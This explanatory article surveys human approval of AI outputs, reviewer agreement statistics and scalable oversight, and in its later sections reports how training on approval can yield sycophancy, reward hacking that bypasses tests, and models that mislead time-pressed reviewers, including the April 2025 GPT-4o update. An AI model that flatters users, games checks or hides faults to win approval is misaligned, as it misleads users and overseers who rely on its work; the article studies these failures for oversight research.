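# Human approval of AI outputs, what it costs, and where expert judgement runs short

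## What human approval is and why it serves as the baseline

Human approval is a person's verdict that an AI system's output is good. It can be a yes or no, a score, or a preference for one output over another. It is the simplest way to oversee an AI system, and much oversight research tries to make these verdicts cheaper or more accurate.

In an everyday case from software development, a coding agent (a language model set up to carry out programming tasks by itself) is asked to fix a bug. It edits the code, runs some tests and submits a pull request, a proposed change that stays separate from the main code until somebody merges it. One of the project's maintainers then has to decide whether the change fixes the bug and whether it breaks something else or opens a security hole. The maintainer needs to know what the change was for, how the surrounding code works and what the agent's tests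 leave out, and may also want to read the log of the agent's steps. If the maintainer does all this without AI help, as for a colleague's change, the practice is direct human evaluation. The person who judges is the reviewer, who may be anyone from a crowd worker to a specialist, and each recorded verdict is a label.

### Training, measuring and gating

Developers use labels to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce outputs like the better-rewarded ones. No formula computes how helpful an answer is, so a person's verdict can serve as the reward. Training needs far more verdicts than people can give, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, on a limited set of human labels to predict what the reviewer would have said. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*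 (Leike et al., 2018) made this the centre of a research programme, in which a system first learns a reward function from the user's feedback and then uses it to train an agent.

Human verdicts are also used to measure models, but a bare yes or no can mislead. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, gathered 9,799 pull requests from five coding agents, all with some human comment. Of these, 6,179 were merged and 3,620 were rejected. The researchers read 353 of the rejected ones by hand. Only 35.7% showed a clear failure by the agent, such as a failing test or a reviewer's remark that the change did not work. Another 31.2% were rejected for workflow reasons, because the change duplicated another or nobody followed it up. The remaining 33.1% had no visible reason for the rejection. Clear failures made up 24.2% of the rejections for Devin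 and 47.8% for OpenAI Codex, so ranking the two agents by rejections would partly rank the projects they worked in. Merges also need careful reading, since reviewers had asked for revisions or added their own code in 15.4% of those inspected.

Approval can also work as a gate, where an output is used only after a person approves it. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' attempts to make software run faster, compared 1,059 pull requests from agents with 953 from people in five code repositories. Overall, 41% of the agents' changes were merged, compared with 80% of the people's. Reviewers other than the author approved 35% of the agents' changes and 53% of the people's, and almost all approved changes were merged (95% and 96%). Among changes without such approval, 61% of the people's were still merged, mostly by their own authors, compared with 12% of the agents'. If unapproved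 human changes had merged at the agents' rate, the human total would have been about 57%, so merging without approval explains more of the gap than the difference in approval rates does.

Many projects make little use of human approval. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests by agents and finds no recorded review for 61% of them. Other AI agents alone reviewed a further 23%, and humans visibly participated in about 16%. A maintainer can read a change and merge it without comment, so the lack of a recorded review does not prove that nobody looked. Practice also varies widely. In the five repositories covered by *Merged, Not Measured*, 89% of agents' changes received a review or comment from another account.

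The effect of a mistaken verdict depends on how the verdict is used. At a gate, it lets through one bad output or blocks one good one. In measurement, random errors (noise) tend to cancel when enough reviewers judge enough outputs, but errors that reviewers share (systematic errors) do not. If most reviewers like confident prose, adding more reviewers won't remove that bias, and a model trained on their labels will learn to write confident prose.

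### The baseline in two senses

When researchers call human judgement a baseline, they may mean that it is the default method of oversight or that it is the control condition in an experiment. To find out whether an AI assistant helps reviewers, an experimenter has to know how well they do alone. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman and colleagues (2022) let people chat with an unreliable language model while they worked on hard questions, and compared their results with the model's own and with the same people's unaided performance. The assisted participants did substantially better than either. The comparison with unaided performance shows whether the assistant helped, and the comparison with the model shows whether the people improved on its answers.

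*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025), an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, treats human approval as the "obvious, baseline method" of checking alignment research done by AI systems. Alignment research is work on getting AI systems to behave as people intend. Under this method, humans evaluate the research directly, as they would evaluate similar work by human colleagues.

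There is a fairly strong case for starting with human approval, at least where the aim is only to match the best human experts. Fields already rely on experts' judgement to decide which work is of top quality. Researchers also could not produce their work without judging it as they go. And anyone who thinks humans could eventually solve the alignment problem unaided already assumes that humans would recognise a solution. These points might suggest that direct evaluation is enough in principle, or close to it, leaving aside practical matters such as a shortage of data.

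Carlsmith raises that view but qualifies it. The argument shows only that people can judge human work, and work by AI systems may be harder to judge. Carlsmith also points out that alignment researchers disagree about which existing research is good, which raises the question of whose verdict should count as expert.

### Judging an output and judging the process behind it

Carlsmith's distinction between an output and the process that made it explains why human work may be easier to judge. A reader can evaluate the output of a string theory textbook by working through its claims. Someone who cannot follow the physics can still evaluate the process by checking who wrote the book and whether other physicists reviewed it. Most real judgements combine the two. A detective believes an alibi partly because the story is consistent and partly because few people could invent one that detailed. The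 same alibi would be much weaker evidence if the suspect could invent such stories at will.

In code review, too, a manager's check may be good enough to catch an employee's honest mistakes but too weak to catch a bug the employee has deliberately hidden. The check is adequate as long as the manager has good reason to think the employee is not hiding bugs. That reason comes from outside the code, from years of working together or from what the employee stands to lose.

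Reviewers can usually assume that a colleague made an honest attempt at good research, but they have less basis for assuming this of an AI system. A model that developers have trained on approval may have learned to play to the reviewer's biases (sycophancy) or to get a good score by cheating, for instance by bypassing the tests that its code was supposed to pass (reward hacking). Neither requires a plan to deceive. Because reviewers have less evidence about the process, they must rely more on inspecting the output, so the same reading of the same code supports a weaker conclusion when an agent wrote it.

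Reviewers' approval may depend on whether code comes from a bot or a human. *Merged, Not Measured* reports that in the crewAI project, agent-written fixes stalled at approval under a bot account, while the same deletion of code merged under a human author. That is only a handful of cases, and a bot's pull request may simply be easier to ignore.

People can still get some evidence about an AI's process. Carlsmith suggests studying how models generalise. If people can check physics problems of difficulty one and two but not three, they can train a model on level one and test it on level two. Its performance there is some evidence about how it will do on level three. Tools that reveal what a model is internally trying to do would help more, if they were good enough. But a model that was deliberately gaming its overseers could spoil the behavioural evidence, and possibly the internal evidence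 too.

### Too expensive to judge, or beyond judging

Scalable oversight deals with cases where direct evaluation is not enough. The term covers two rather different problems, the original one being cost. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) considers a designer who knows the correct objective, or can at least consult a person about it, but cannot afford to do so often.

Amodei and colleagues give the example of an office-cleaning robot that should throw away stray candy wrappers but put aside stray phones. It could ask the office workers whether they have lost anything, but it cannot keep asking. Ideally, the designer would reward the robot according to how happy the user would be after inspecting the room closely for a few hours. That takes too long to do for every training example, so training has to rely on quicker signals, such as whether the user looks pleased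 or whether any dirt is visible. A robot could satisfy the visible-dirt check by covering up the mess. Amodei and colleagues describe the task as making efficient use of a "limited oversight budget", for example by combining a few thorough evaluations with frequent use of an imperfect substitute. They assume that a user who does spend hours inspecting the room will judge it correctly.

Later work often drops that assumption. Bowman and colleagues define scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform humans on most of the skills a task requires. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) refers to tasks "too complex for direct human understanding and verification". The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists the expense of frequent evaluation and the difficulty of evaluating complex outputs as separate sources of the problem.

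In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris (2024) argues that attention has shifted too far towards outputs that humans could never understand. Those outputs are part of the subject, but the more central case, in Shlegeris's view, is an AI that takes a great many actions. A person could understand any one of them after long enough study, but nobody can study them all for that long. On this view, a good oversight method produces better verdicts for the same amount of human time.

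Suppose a project has 1,000 hours of reviewer time and an agent that produces 10,000 code changes. Spread evenly, that is six minutes per change. Reviewers will catch a flaw that takes five minutes to find but miss one that takes three hours, even though any competent reviewer could find it and the project could spend three hours on each of a few suspicious changes. The review budget per action therefore determines how subtle a flaw can be and still get caught, and no sensible project sets that anywhere near its total budget.

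If a flaw would take 5,000 hours to find, the project could not find it even by dropping everything else. Shlegeris notes that for outputs this subtle, it makes no difference whether one says the overseers lack the time for the check or could never do it.

Shlegeris has another reason for thinking that most cases fall short of this point. He thinks much of the risk from AI comes from early transformative models that are not much smarter than humans. Such a model could quite plausibly do something dangerous that a routine check would miss, but it seems implausible that a whole project's resources would fail to uncover it. This argument rests on a judgement about which models matter most, and it is weaker in any field where models are far better than the experts. Researchers should therefore assume they can produce a few labels, slowly and at great expense, rather than none. *Balancing Label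 Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) uses the same cost-based definition. Its example is deciding whether complex AI-written software contains subtle security holes, where reliable labels are possible but extremely expensive.

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before the output exceeds expert understanding. Experience with AI-written code has so far fitted this view. In the open-source AI projects they studied, the median regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in the first quarter of 2024. Around 80% of pull requests with no detected AI use still received a formal human review, as before. But reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell to 36% of the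 earlier rate for changes with detectable AI use and to 46% for the rest. Comments are a crude measure of attention, and because the rate fell in both groups, AI authorship alone cannot explain the drop. Even so, reviewers seem to have kept signing off on code while reading it less closely, and Bodkin and colleagues consider approval without comprehension meaningless.

Cost does not explain one kind of failure in human approval. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe "fuzzy" research tasks, which lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Spending more hours on review may not help with these tasks. When careful verdicts are accurate but expensive, a project can collect a few and use them to measure how often its quick verdicts are wrong. But if the careful reviewers make the same mistake as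 the quick ones, their verdicts will agree, and the quick verdicts will look reliable.

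## How reviewers reach a verdict and how often they agree

Most studies of human review report how often reviewers agree, because researchers can measure agreement without knowing the right answer. Two reviewers who agree may both be right, or may have made the same mistake. How strongly their agreement suggests they are right depends on what they read, what they checked and the form of their verdict.

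### One review from instructions to verdict

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) describes its review process in unusual detail. The researchers were training a language model to summarise Reddit posts and needed people to judge which of two summaries was better. They first compared many summaries themselves and discussed disagreements with a few hired reviewers, then wrote instructions for a larger group. New reviewers had a paid training round where they sometimes saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Only those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough stayed on.

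In the main phase, a reviewer read the summaries before the original post and wrote down what each one seemed to mean. This exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post might have missed. The reviewer then compared the two summaries and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better. Most comparisons went to a single reviewer, but 10–20% of each reviewer's comparisons came from a shared pool. The researchers used these to measure agreement and discuss disputed cases with the reviewers.

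Professional work takes longer to check than a summary of a short post. In *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark with tasks from 44 occupations (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), graders who worked in the relevant occupation received the original request, any reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, at least one of them by a human professional. Ranking the pieces and justifying the ranking in writing took them over an hour per comparison on average.

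When reviewers disagree, a project can average their verdicts, ask them to discuss the case or bring in another person. *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning*, a study of AI answers to medical case descriptions, used two of these methods. Two experts scored 360 answers from 0 to 24 and differed on 125 of them, mostly by a point or two. The researchers averaged the two scores when the gap was small, but used a third expert's score for the 18 largest gaps.

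Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour*, tried to resolve disagreements among reviewers before the main work began. Three experts wrote a scheme for scoring AI responses to people seeking counselling. Seven trained reviewers independently scored a practice set with it, attended a workshop on their disagreements, and then scored the set again. The experts' scores served as the standard.

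### Yes or no, score, comparison or rubric

A yes-or-no verdict suits an approval step because it is quick to give and leads directly to a decision. However, a barely acceptable output gets the same label as an excellent one. Two reviewers who see the same flaws may also give different verdicts because their standards for approval differ.

Scores record how good a reviewer thinks an output is, but one person's 4 may be another's 3. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tried ratings from 1 to 10 and gave them up. Although such ratings can in principle carry more information per label, the researchers found it hard to tell how well a reviewer was doing.

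Pairwise preferences don't require reviewers to share a scale, because a strict reviewer and a lenient one can still agree on which output is better. However, they don't show whether either output is good enough to use. Ranking several outputs at once gives more comparisons for the same amount of reading. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, had reviewers rank between four and nine responses to each request. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairs, but these overlap heavily and so carry less information than 36 separate judgements. The same reviewers also scored quality from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a response had made up facts.

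Whether reviewers rate or rank outputs can affect the result. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites work by Bansal and colleagues in which people's ratings and rankings often implied conflicting preferences.

An overall score or preference also hides how the reviewer weighed different faults. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowd workers rate the overall quality of AI outputs and another mark specific errors in them. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, so a model could score well overall while getting facts wrong.

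A rubric lists each criterion for judging an answer separately. HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, uses rubrics written by physicians, and *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it. In *A scalable framework for evaluating health language models*, Metwally and McDuff (2025) replaced multi-point scales with many narrow yes-or-no questions, and agreement between reviewers rose significantly. The full list was too long for people to complete, so the researchers kept only the questions relevant to each answer, which made the method faster than the scales. They accept that a graded score can sometimes capture nuance that a yes or no misses.

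Rubrics also omit whatever their writers did not think of, and reviewers may not judge each criterion separately. Hosking and colleagues showed crowd workers some responses that belonged to a different request. The workers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, although the instructions asked them to judge factuality regardless of the request. Apparently, once they had decided a response was bad, they also expected it to be wrong.

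There is little standardisation in practice. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies and found that five-point scales and home-made rubrics were common, and that panels usually had five people or fewer. A score for "accuracy" may therefore mean different things in different studies.

### Raw agreement and agreement beyond chance

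Raw agreement is the share of outputs on which reviewers give the same verdict. It can look high simply because one verdict is common. Suppose reviewers A and B each judge 100 code changes and each approve 80:

| | B approves | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A approves** | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| **A rejects** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 80 changes out of 100. But if each had approved 80% of the changes at random, they would still both have approved 64% of them (0.8 × 0.8) and both rejected 4% (0.2 × 0.2), for an agreement of 68%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the reviewers filled:

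κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. If A and B had each approved half the changes and still agreed on 80, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.6. The lower figure reflects a real weakness in how they agree on rejections, which matter most at a gate. Both reviewers rejected only 10 of the 30 changes in the table that at least one of them rejected.

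When reviewers give scores, researchers often measure agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the outputs rather than between the reviewers. By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor. Both ICC and kappa tend to fall when the outputs are similar in quality, so a low value doesn't always mean the reviewers were careless.

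### How often reviewers have agreed

In the 2019 experiments by Ziegler and colleagues, reviewers chose the best of four outputs, so two people choosing at random would have agreed 25% of the time. Hired reviewers agreed with the researchers 44% of the time when judging sentiment and 38% when judging summaries. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

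Stiennon and colleagues worked much more closely with their reviewers and used two-way comparisons, where chance agreement is 50%. On one set of summaries, reviewers agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues then found similar rates on a wider range of tasks. The reviewers who produced their training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate, unscreened group agreed 77.3% of the time.

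Experts judging professional work have not done better on raw agreement. GDPval's graders agreed 70.8% of the time. They could prefer the model's work, prefer the human's or call a tie, and a tie set against a clear preference counted as half an agreement. Patwardhan and colleagues did not report kappa because, they said, the usual statistics fit such ordered verdicts less well, although weighted versions of kappa exist for ordered scores. Under their measure, two graders drawing at random from the same mix of verdicts would agree at least half the time, so the equivalent of kappa is at most about 0.42.

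Patwardhan and colleagues also asked other experts to reassess work by OpenAI's GPT-5 that had been rated worse than a human's. In 23% of these second ratings, the expert thought the model's work was better.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) is the best analysis of agreement on HealthBench. It covers 60,896 yes-or-no judgements by 186 physicians on whether a response met a given criterion. There were 29,511 cases, nearly all with exactly two judges, and the physicians split on 22.5% of them. They agreed on the other 77.5%, but chance alone would give about 65% agreement because 77% of all verdicts were "yes". That puts kappa a little under 0.4, close to the code-review example above.

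Some studies report much higher figures. The two experts who scored the medical case answers reached an ICC of 0.972. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, three reviewers scored 900 answers to questions drawn from a German guideline on oral cancer, with an ICC of 0.959 for accuracy and 0.737 for clarity. These values describe the average of the three reviewers' scores, which is more reliable than a single reviewer's score. Agreement may have been higher on accuracy because the guideline works almost as an answer key, while reviewers have nothing comparable for judging clarity.

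The same pair of experts can also agree well on one question and poorly on another. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from AI, two experts judged 60 responses. Their kappa was 0.80 on how much a response soothed the user and 0.40 on how much it endorsed the user, though the second figure is very uncertain because there were so few responses.

Agreement also depends on how different the outputs are. Stiennon and colleagues found agreement of about 65% when their least proficient reviewers compared two summaries from the same trained model, and about 85% when the most proficient compared a weaker model's summary with a human's. GDPval's graders likewise agreed most about the least capable models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's. If models keep improving, agreement may fall even if reviewers are just as skilled.

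### What more reviewers can and cannot fix

Suppose that each reviewer gives the right yes-or-no verdict 80% of the time and that their errors are independent. With five reviewers, the majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

- exactly three right: 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² ≈ 0.205
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 ≈ 0.410
- all five right: 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.328

These add up to about 94%. The errors are noise, and adding reviewers steadily removes it.

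Now suppose that the reviewers share a blind spot. For example, none of them has learned to recognise a certain kind of security hole, and a tenth of the outputs contain it. They all give the same wrong verdict on those outputs, but are still right 80% of the time on the rest.

| Reviewers | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% |
| 3 | 90% | 81% |
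| 5 | 94% | 85% |
| 11 | 99% | 89% |

If all reviewers share a blind spot that makes them misjudge the same tenth of outputs, the majority can be right at most 90% of the time, however many reviewers take part. Extra reviewers still help on the other outputs.

The blind spot also makes the reviewers look more consistent. With independent errors, two of them agree 68% of the time, either because both are right (64%) or because both are wrong (4%). With the blind spot, they agree on all of the affected outputs and 68% of the others, or about 71% overall. Agreement rises even though each reviewer is less accurate. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback in language generation, also notes that annotators may all agree on a judgement and be mistaken.

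Majority votes among real reviewers help less than they would if reviewers erred independently. When Stiennon and colleagues took the most common verdict of three reviewers, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. It would have risen to about 81% if each reviewer had independently matched the researchers 72% of the time and all comparisons had been equally hard. Some comparisons were probably hard for everyone, and the researchers' own choices were not a perfect standard.

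Discussion had a larger effect, since the researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. But reviewers who confer no longer judge independently, and one persuasive colleague can lead a whole group to a wrong answer. To find shared errors, a project needs evidence from outside the panel, such as flaws planted in advance, a later outcome or a much more thorough check.

### What shifts a verdict when quality stays the same

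Hosking and colleagues studied how an answer's confidence affects error detection. They instructed models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, hid the instruction from crowd workers, and asked the workers to mark errors. The researchers themselves then carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error. Crowd workers missed factual errors overall, and missed more when the answer sounded assertive. The researchers' own verdicts are an imperfect standard, but the result is a clear example of an error that reviewers share.

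Studies differ on how strongly reviewers prefer longer responses. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, reports that Hindi-speaking annotators preferred the longer response in 85.6% of comparisons when judging relevance, the strongest preference among its languages. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found only a modest lean towards longer responses in the preference data it examined. Longer answers may also contain more useful material, so a preference for them is not necessarily a bias.

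*JudgmentBench* (2026) shows how hard it is to separate the effects of length and quality. The researchers deliberately varied the quality of outputs, and the better output was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs. People picked it only 66.9% of the time, so they were not choosing by length alone. In a follow-up, the researchers made the weaker output the longer one and asked the same people to judge again. But changing an output's length can also change its substance, and the researchers concluded that their test could not isolate length bias.

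Reviewers also need instructions on whether to count formatting as part of quality. GDPval's experts considered layout and style as well as correctness, and GPT-5 lost mostly because of formatting errors. When Patwardhan and colleagues told the model to check its files more carefully, including how the pages looked, its win rate rose by five percentage points. Layout is part of the quality of a slide deck that a client will see, but a reviewer who is swayed by neat tables in a safety analysis is making a mistake.

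Time pressure probably strengthens all these effects, because a reviewer with less time has to rely more on what is visible at a glance. Hosking and colleagues point out that annotators look for shortcuts, and that fluency is much easier to judge than truth. In their study, chance-corrected agreement was 0.94 on whether a response was a refusal, which is easy to see, and 0.64 on whether it contained factual errors, which takes work to establish. This is only indirect evidence, since they did not vary the time allowed.

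Knowing who made an output can also affect a reviewer's verdict. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked code reviewers how willing they would be to accept, without further explanation, a change that had passed its automated tests. For changes that tidy up code without altering what it does, 146 respondents were less willing if an AI had written the change, and 21 were more willing. The survey found no evidence that experience reduced this gap. Respondents were not making decisions about real code, so their actual reviews may differ. Some extra caution towards AI-written changes may also be justified.

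### When experts differ and there is no answer key

Experts may disagree because one of them has overlooked something, in which case more time or a second opinion should help. But they may also disagree because they lack information or have different views of what makes an output good.

In HealthBench, Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians split on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% of cases with no such uncertainty and 13.4% of cases where the medicine itself was uncertain. One plausible reason is that physicians can agree that a response should admit medical uncertainty, but fill in missing facts differently. Adding the missing context should reduce disagreement, but probably not by much, since this factor explained only about 3% of the variation.

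Most of the disagreement was specific to the case. Some physicians were more lenient than others, but this accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Nobody judged the same case twice, so the data cannot show how much of the rest was chance and how much came from stable differences of opinion. Chance could be a large part of it. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined biopsies with borderline abnormal cells repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

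In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) found that disagreement among mental health experts was clearly not random. Three psychiatrists attended a 90-minute session to align their standards, then scored 360 AI responses on eight factors. The single-rater ICC ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and the psychiatrists disagreed more over responses about suicidal thoughts than over those about attention disorders.

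Agreement was worst on whether a response made the AI's limits clear. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the responses a 2 out of 5 for this. When a colleague gave a response a 4, this psychiatrist gave it a 2 in 96% of cases. Interviews showed that they disagreed because the stricter psychiatrist gave high marks only if the response reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional, while the more lenient one was satisfied if it did not pose as therapy and suggested professional help.

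Jafari and colleagues regard both positions as clinically defensible and argue that averaging them produces a score that reflects nobody's judgement. Three people are too few to show how common each view is among psychiatrists, and more specific instructions might have removed much of this gap. But to write those instructions, someone would have had to decide whether the reminder was required, and checking the responses more carefully could not have settled that.

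Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that benchmarks keep the full distribution of expert verdicts, so that a model that agrees with a minority of physicians isn't simply marked wrong. That works for measurement, but an approval gate must still produce a single decision. Where the experts' standards differ, a majority vote may depend mainly on who was on the panel.

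## What happens when a model is trained to win approval

When developers train a model on reviewers' verdicts, it produces more of the kinds of output that reviewers approve. These include both good work and bad work whose faults the reviewers miss. The errors they catch become rare, so most of the remaining errors are ones they miss.

### Selection on approval in a toy population

Suppose that 1,000 outputs from an untrained model include 500 good ones, 400 visibly bad ones and 100 that are bad but convincing. Reviewers approve 80% of the good outputs and 10% of the visibly bad ones. They cannot tell the convincing bad ones from good work, so they approve 80% of those too. Each round of training multiplies the number of outputs of each kind by that kind's approval rate, then scales the results so that the total stays at 1,000.

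| | Before training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 500 | 769 | 825 |
| Visibly bad | 400 | 77 | 10 |
| Bad but convincing | 100 | 154 | 165 |
| Share of all outputs that reviewers approve | 52% | 75% | 79% |
| Share of bad outputs that reviewers approve | 24% | 57% | 76% |

Training cut the number of bad outputs from 500 to 175, but reviewers now approve about three-quarters of the bad outputs, up from about a quarter. The reviewers are as skilled as before, but most of the errors they could catch are gone. A developer who measured their accuracy before training would therefore overestimate it afterwards.

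More rounds of training would change little. The convincing errors level off at about 167 in 1,000 because reviewers approve them at the same rate as good outputs. But a slight preference for either would make a large difference. If reviewers approved 84% of the convincing errors, perhaps because the good outputs admit more doubt, the ratio of convincing errors to good outputs would grow by 5% each round, and the errors would outnumber the good outputs after 33 rounds. If reviewers slightly preferred the good outputs, further training would gradually remove the convincing errors.

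Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out this condition for one fault, agreement with a user's false belief. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) When training pressure is weak, their result comes to:

change in agreement ≈ β × p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

Here p is the share of responses that agreed with the false belief before training, and β is how strongly training favours high rewards. Agreement rises if agreeing responses earn more on average than correcting ones. If the model never agrees with the error (p = 0), training has no agreement to amplify. When β is large, average rewards no longer determine whether agreement rises, because a few agreeing responses with extremely high rewards can outweigh the rest.

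Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above a correction. They used factual questions in which the user suggests or insists on a wrong answer. For each question, they had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model answer each question several times without being told whether to agree, and kept the highest-scoring response. Choosing from more responses made the selected answer more sycophantic on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and more accurate on the rest.

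So the same reward signal can improve most of a model's answers while making a large minority worse. The 30–40% figure applies to questions that contain a user's mistake, not to ordinary use. It also comes from reward models, which may have faults that are absent from the human labels they were trained on.

### An experiment with reviewers short of time

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this kind of training misleads people as well as reward models. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, they trained two small language models and compared human verdicts on the models' outputs before and after training.

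In the reading comprehension task, the model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, each had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, and could consult the passage. In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. The researchers knew the right verdicts because three to five readers had settled each reading question without a time limit, and each programming problem came with an average of 34 tests.

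Wen and colleagues used two reward models for the reading task, but they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model for programming. In a pilot study, reviewers typically wrote two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
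|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chat preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. Reviewers judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazier. On the reading task, the trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more plausible evidence. On the programming task, their faulty programs were harder to read and could pass every test the reviewers wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's, but the reviewer's own tests found errors only in the untrained model's program.

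Later work has cast serious doubt on the explanation of how these models came to be misleading. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the experiment's code and found that it cut the reading passages to about a tenth of their average length. GPT-4o estimated that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The model in training could therefore rarely work out the right answer, and the reward models, which did not see the passage, could not have recognised it. In the terms of the toy population, being convincing gave an output an advantage in training, but being good did not.

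Chandna and colleagues re-ran one of the three settings, reading with general chat preferences. They supplied the full passages, used a newer model that could fit them, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original pattern therefore depended on the particular model or method as well as on the missing text.

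*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team defending its design. The team pointed out that shortened inputs are common in training software, and that withholding the passage from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long source. The second point reasonably describes hurried reviewers, but it does not explain why the model in training should also lack the passage. The 2024 paper had also presented its setup as standard practice.

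Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or re-run the programming setting, where the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. The rise in false approvals still shows how people responded to those models, but the experiment is no longer good evidence that ordinary training produces such models. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

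### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented commercial case is an update to GPT-4o, a model in OpenAI's ChatGPT. The company released it on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

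The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of what the model remembered about a user. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI thought each change looked beneficial by itself. Its early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable responses. OpenAI gave no separate estimate for each change, so it is unknown how much the thumbs data contributed.

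Shapira and colleagues offer an untested conjecture about why such data might be especially risky. When a question contains a mistake, the person who asked it may believe the mistake and will then tend to rate an answer that repeats it more highly. An independent reviewer is less likely to believe it.

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before release:

- Its automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy.
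- In a trial with a small number of users, the users seemed to like the new model.
- Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and did not name sycophancy as the problem.

The company went with the favourable numbers over the experts' unease and released the model, a decision it later called wrong. The user trial was a weak check on this fault because it relied on the same kind of judgement as the new reward. If users like agreement, their ratings will train a model to agree more, and users will then approve of that model in a trial.

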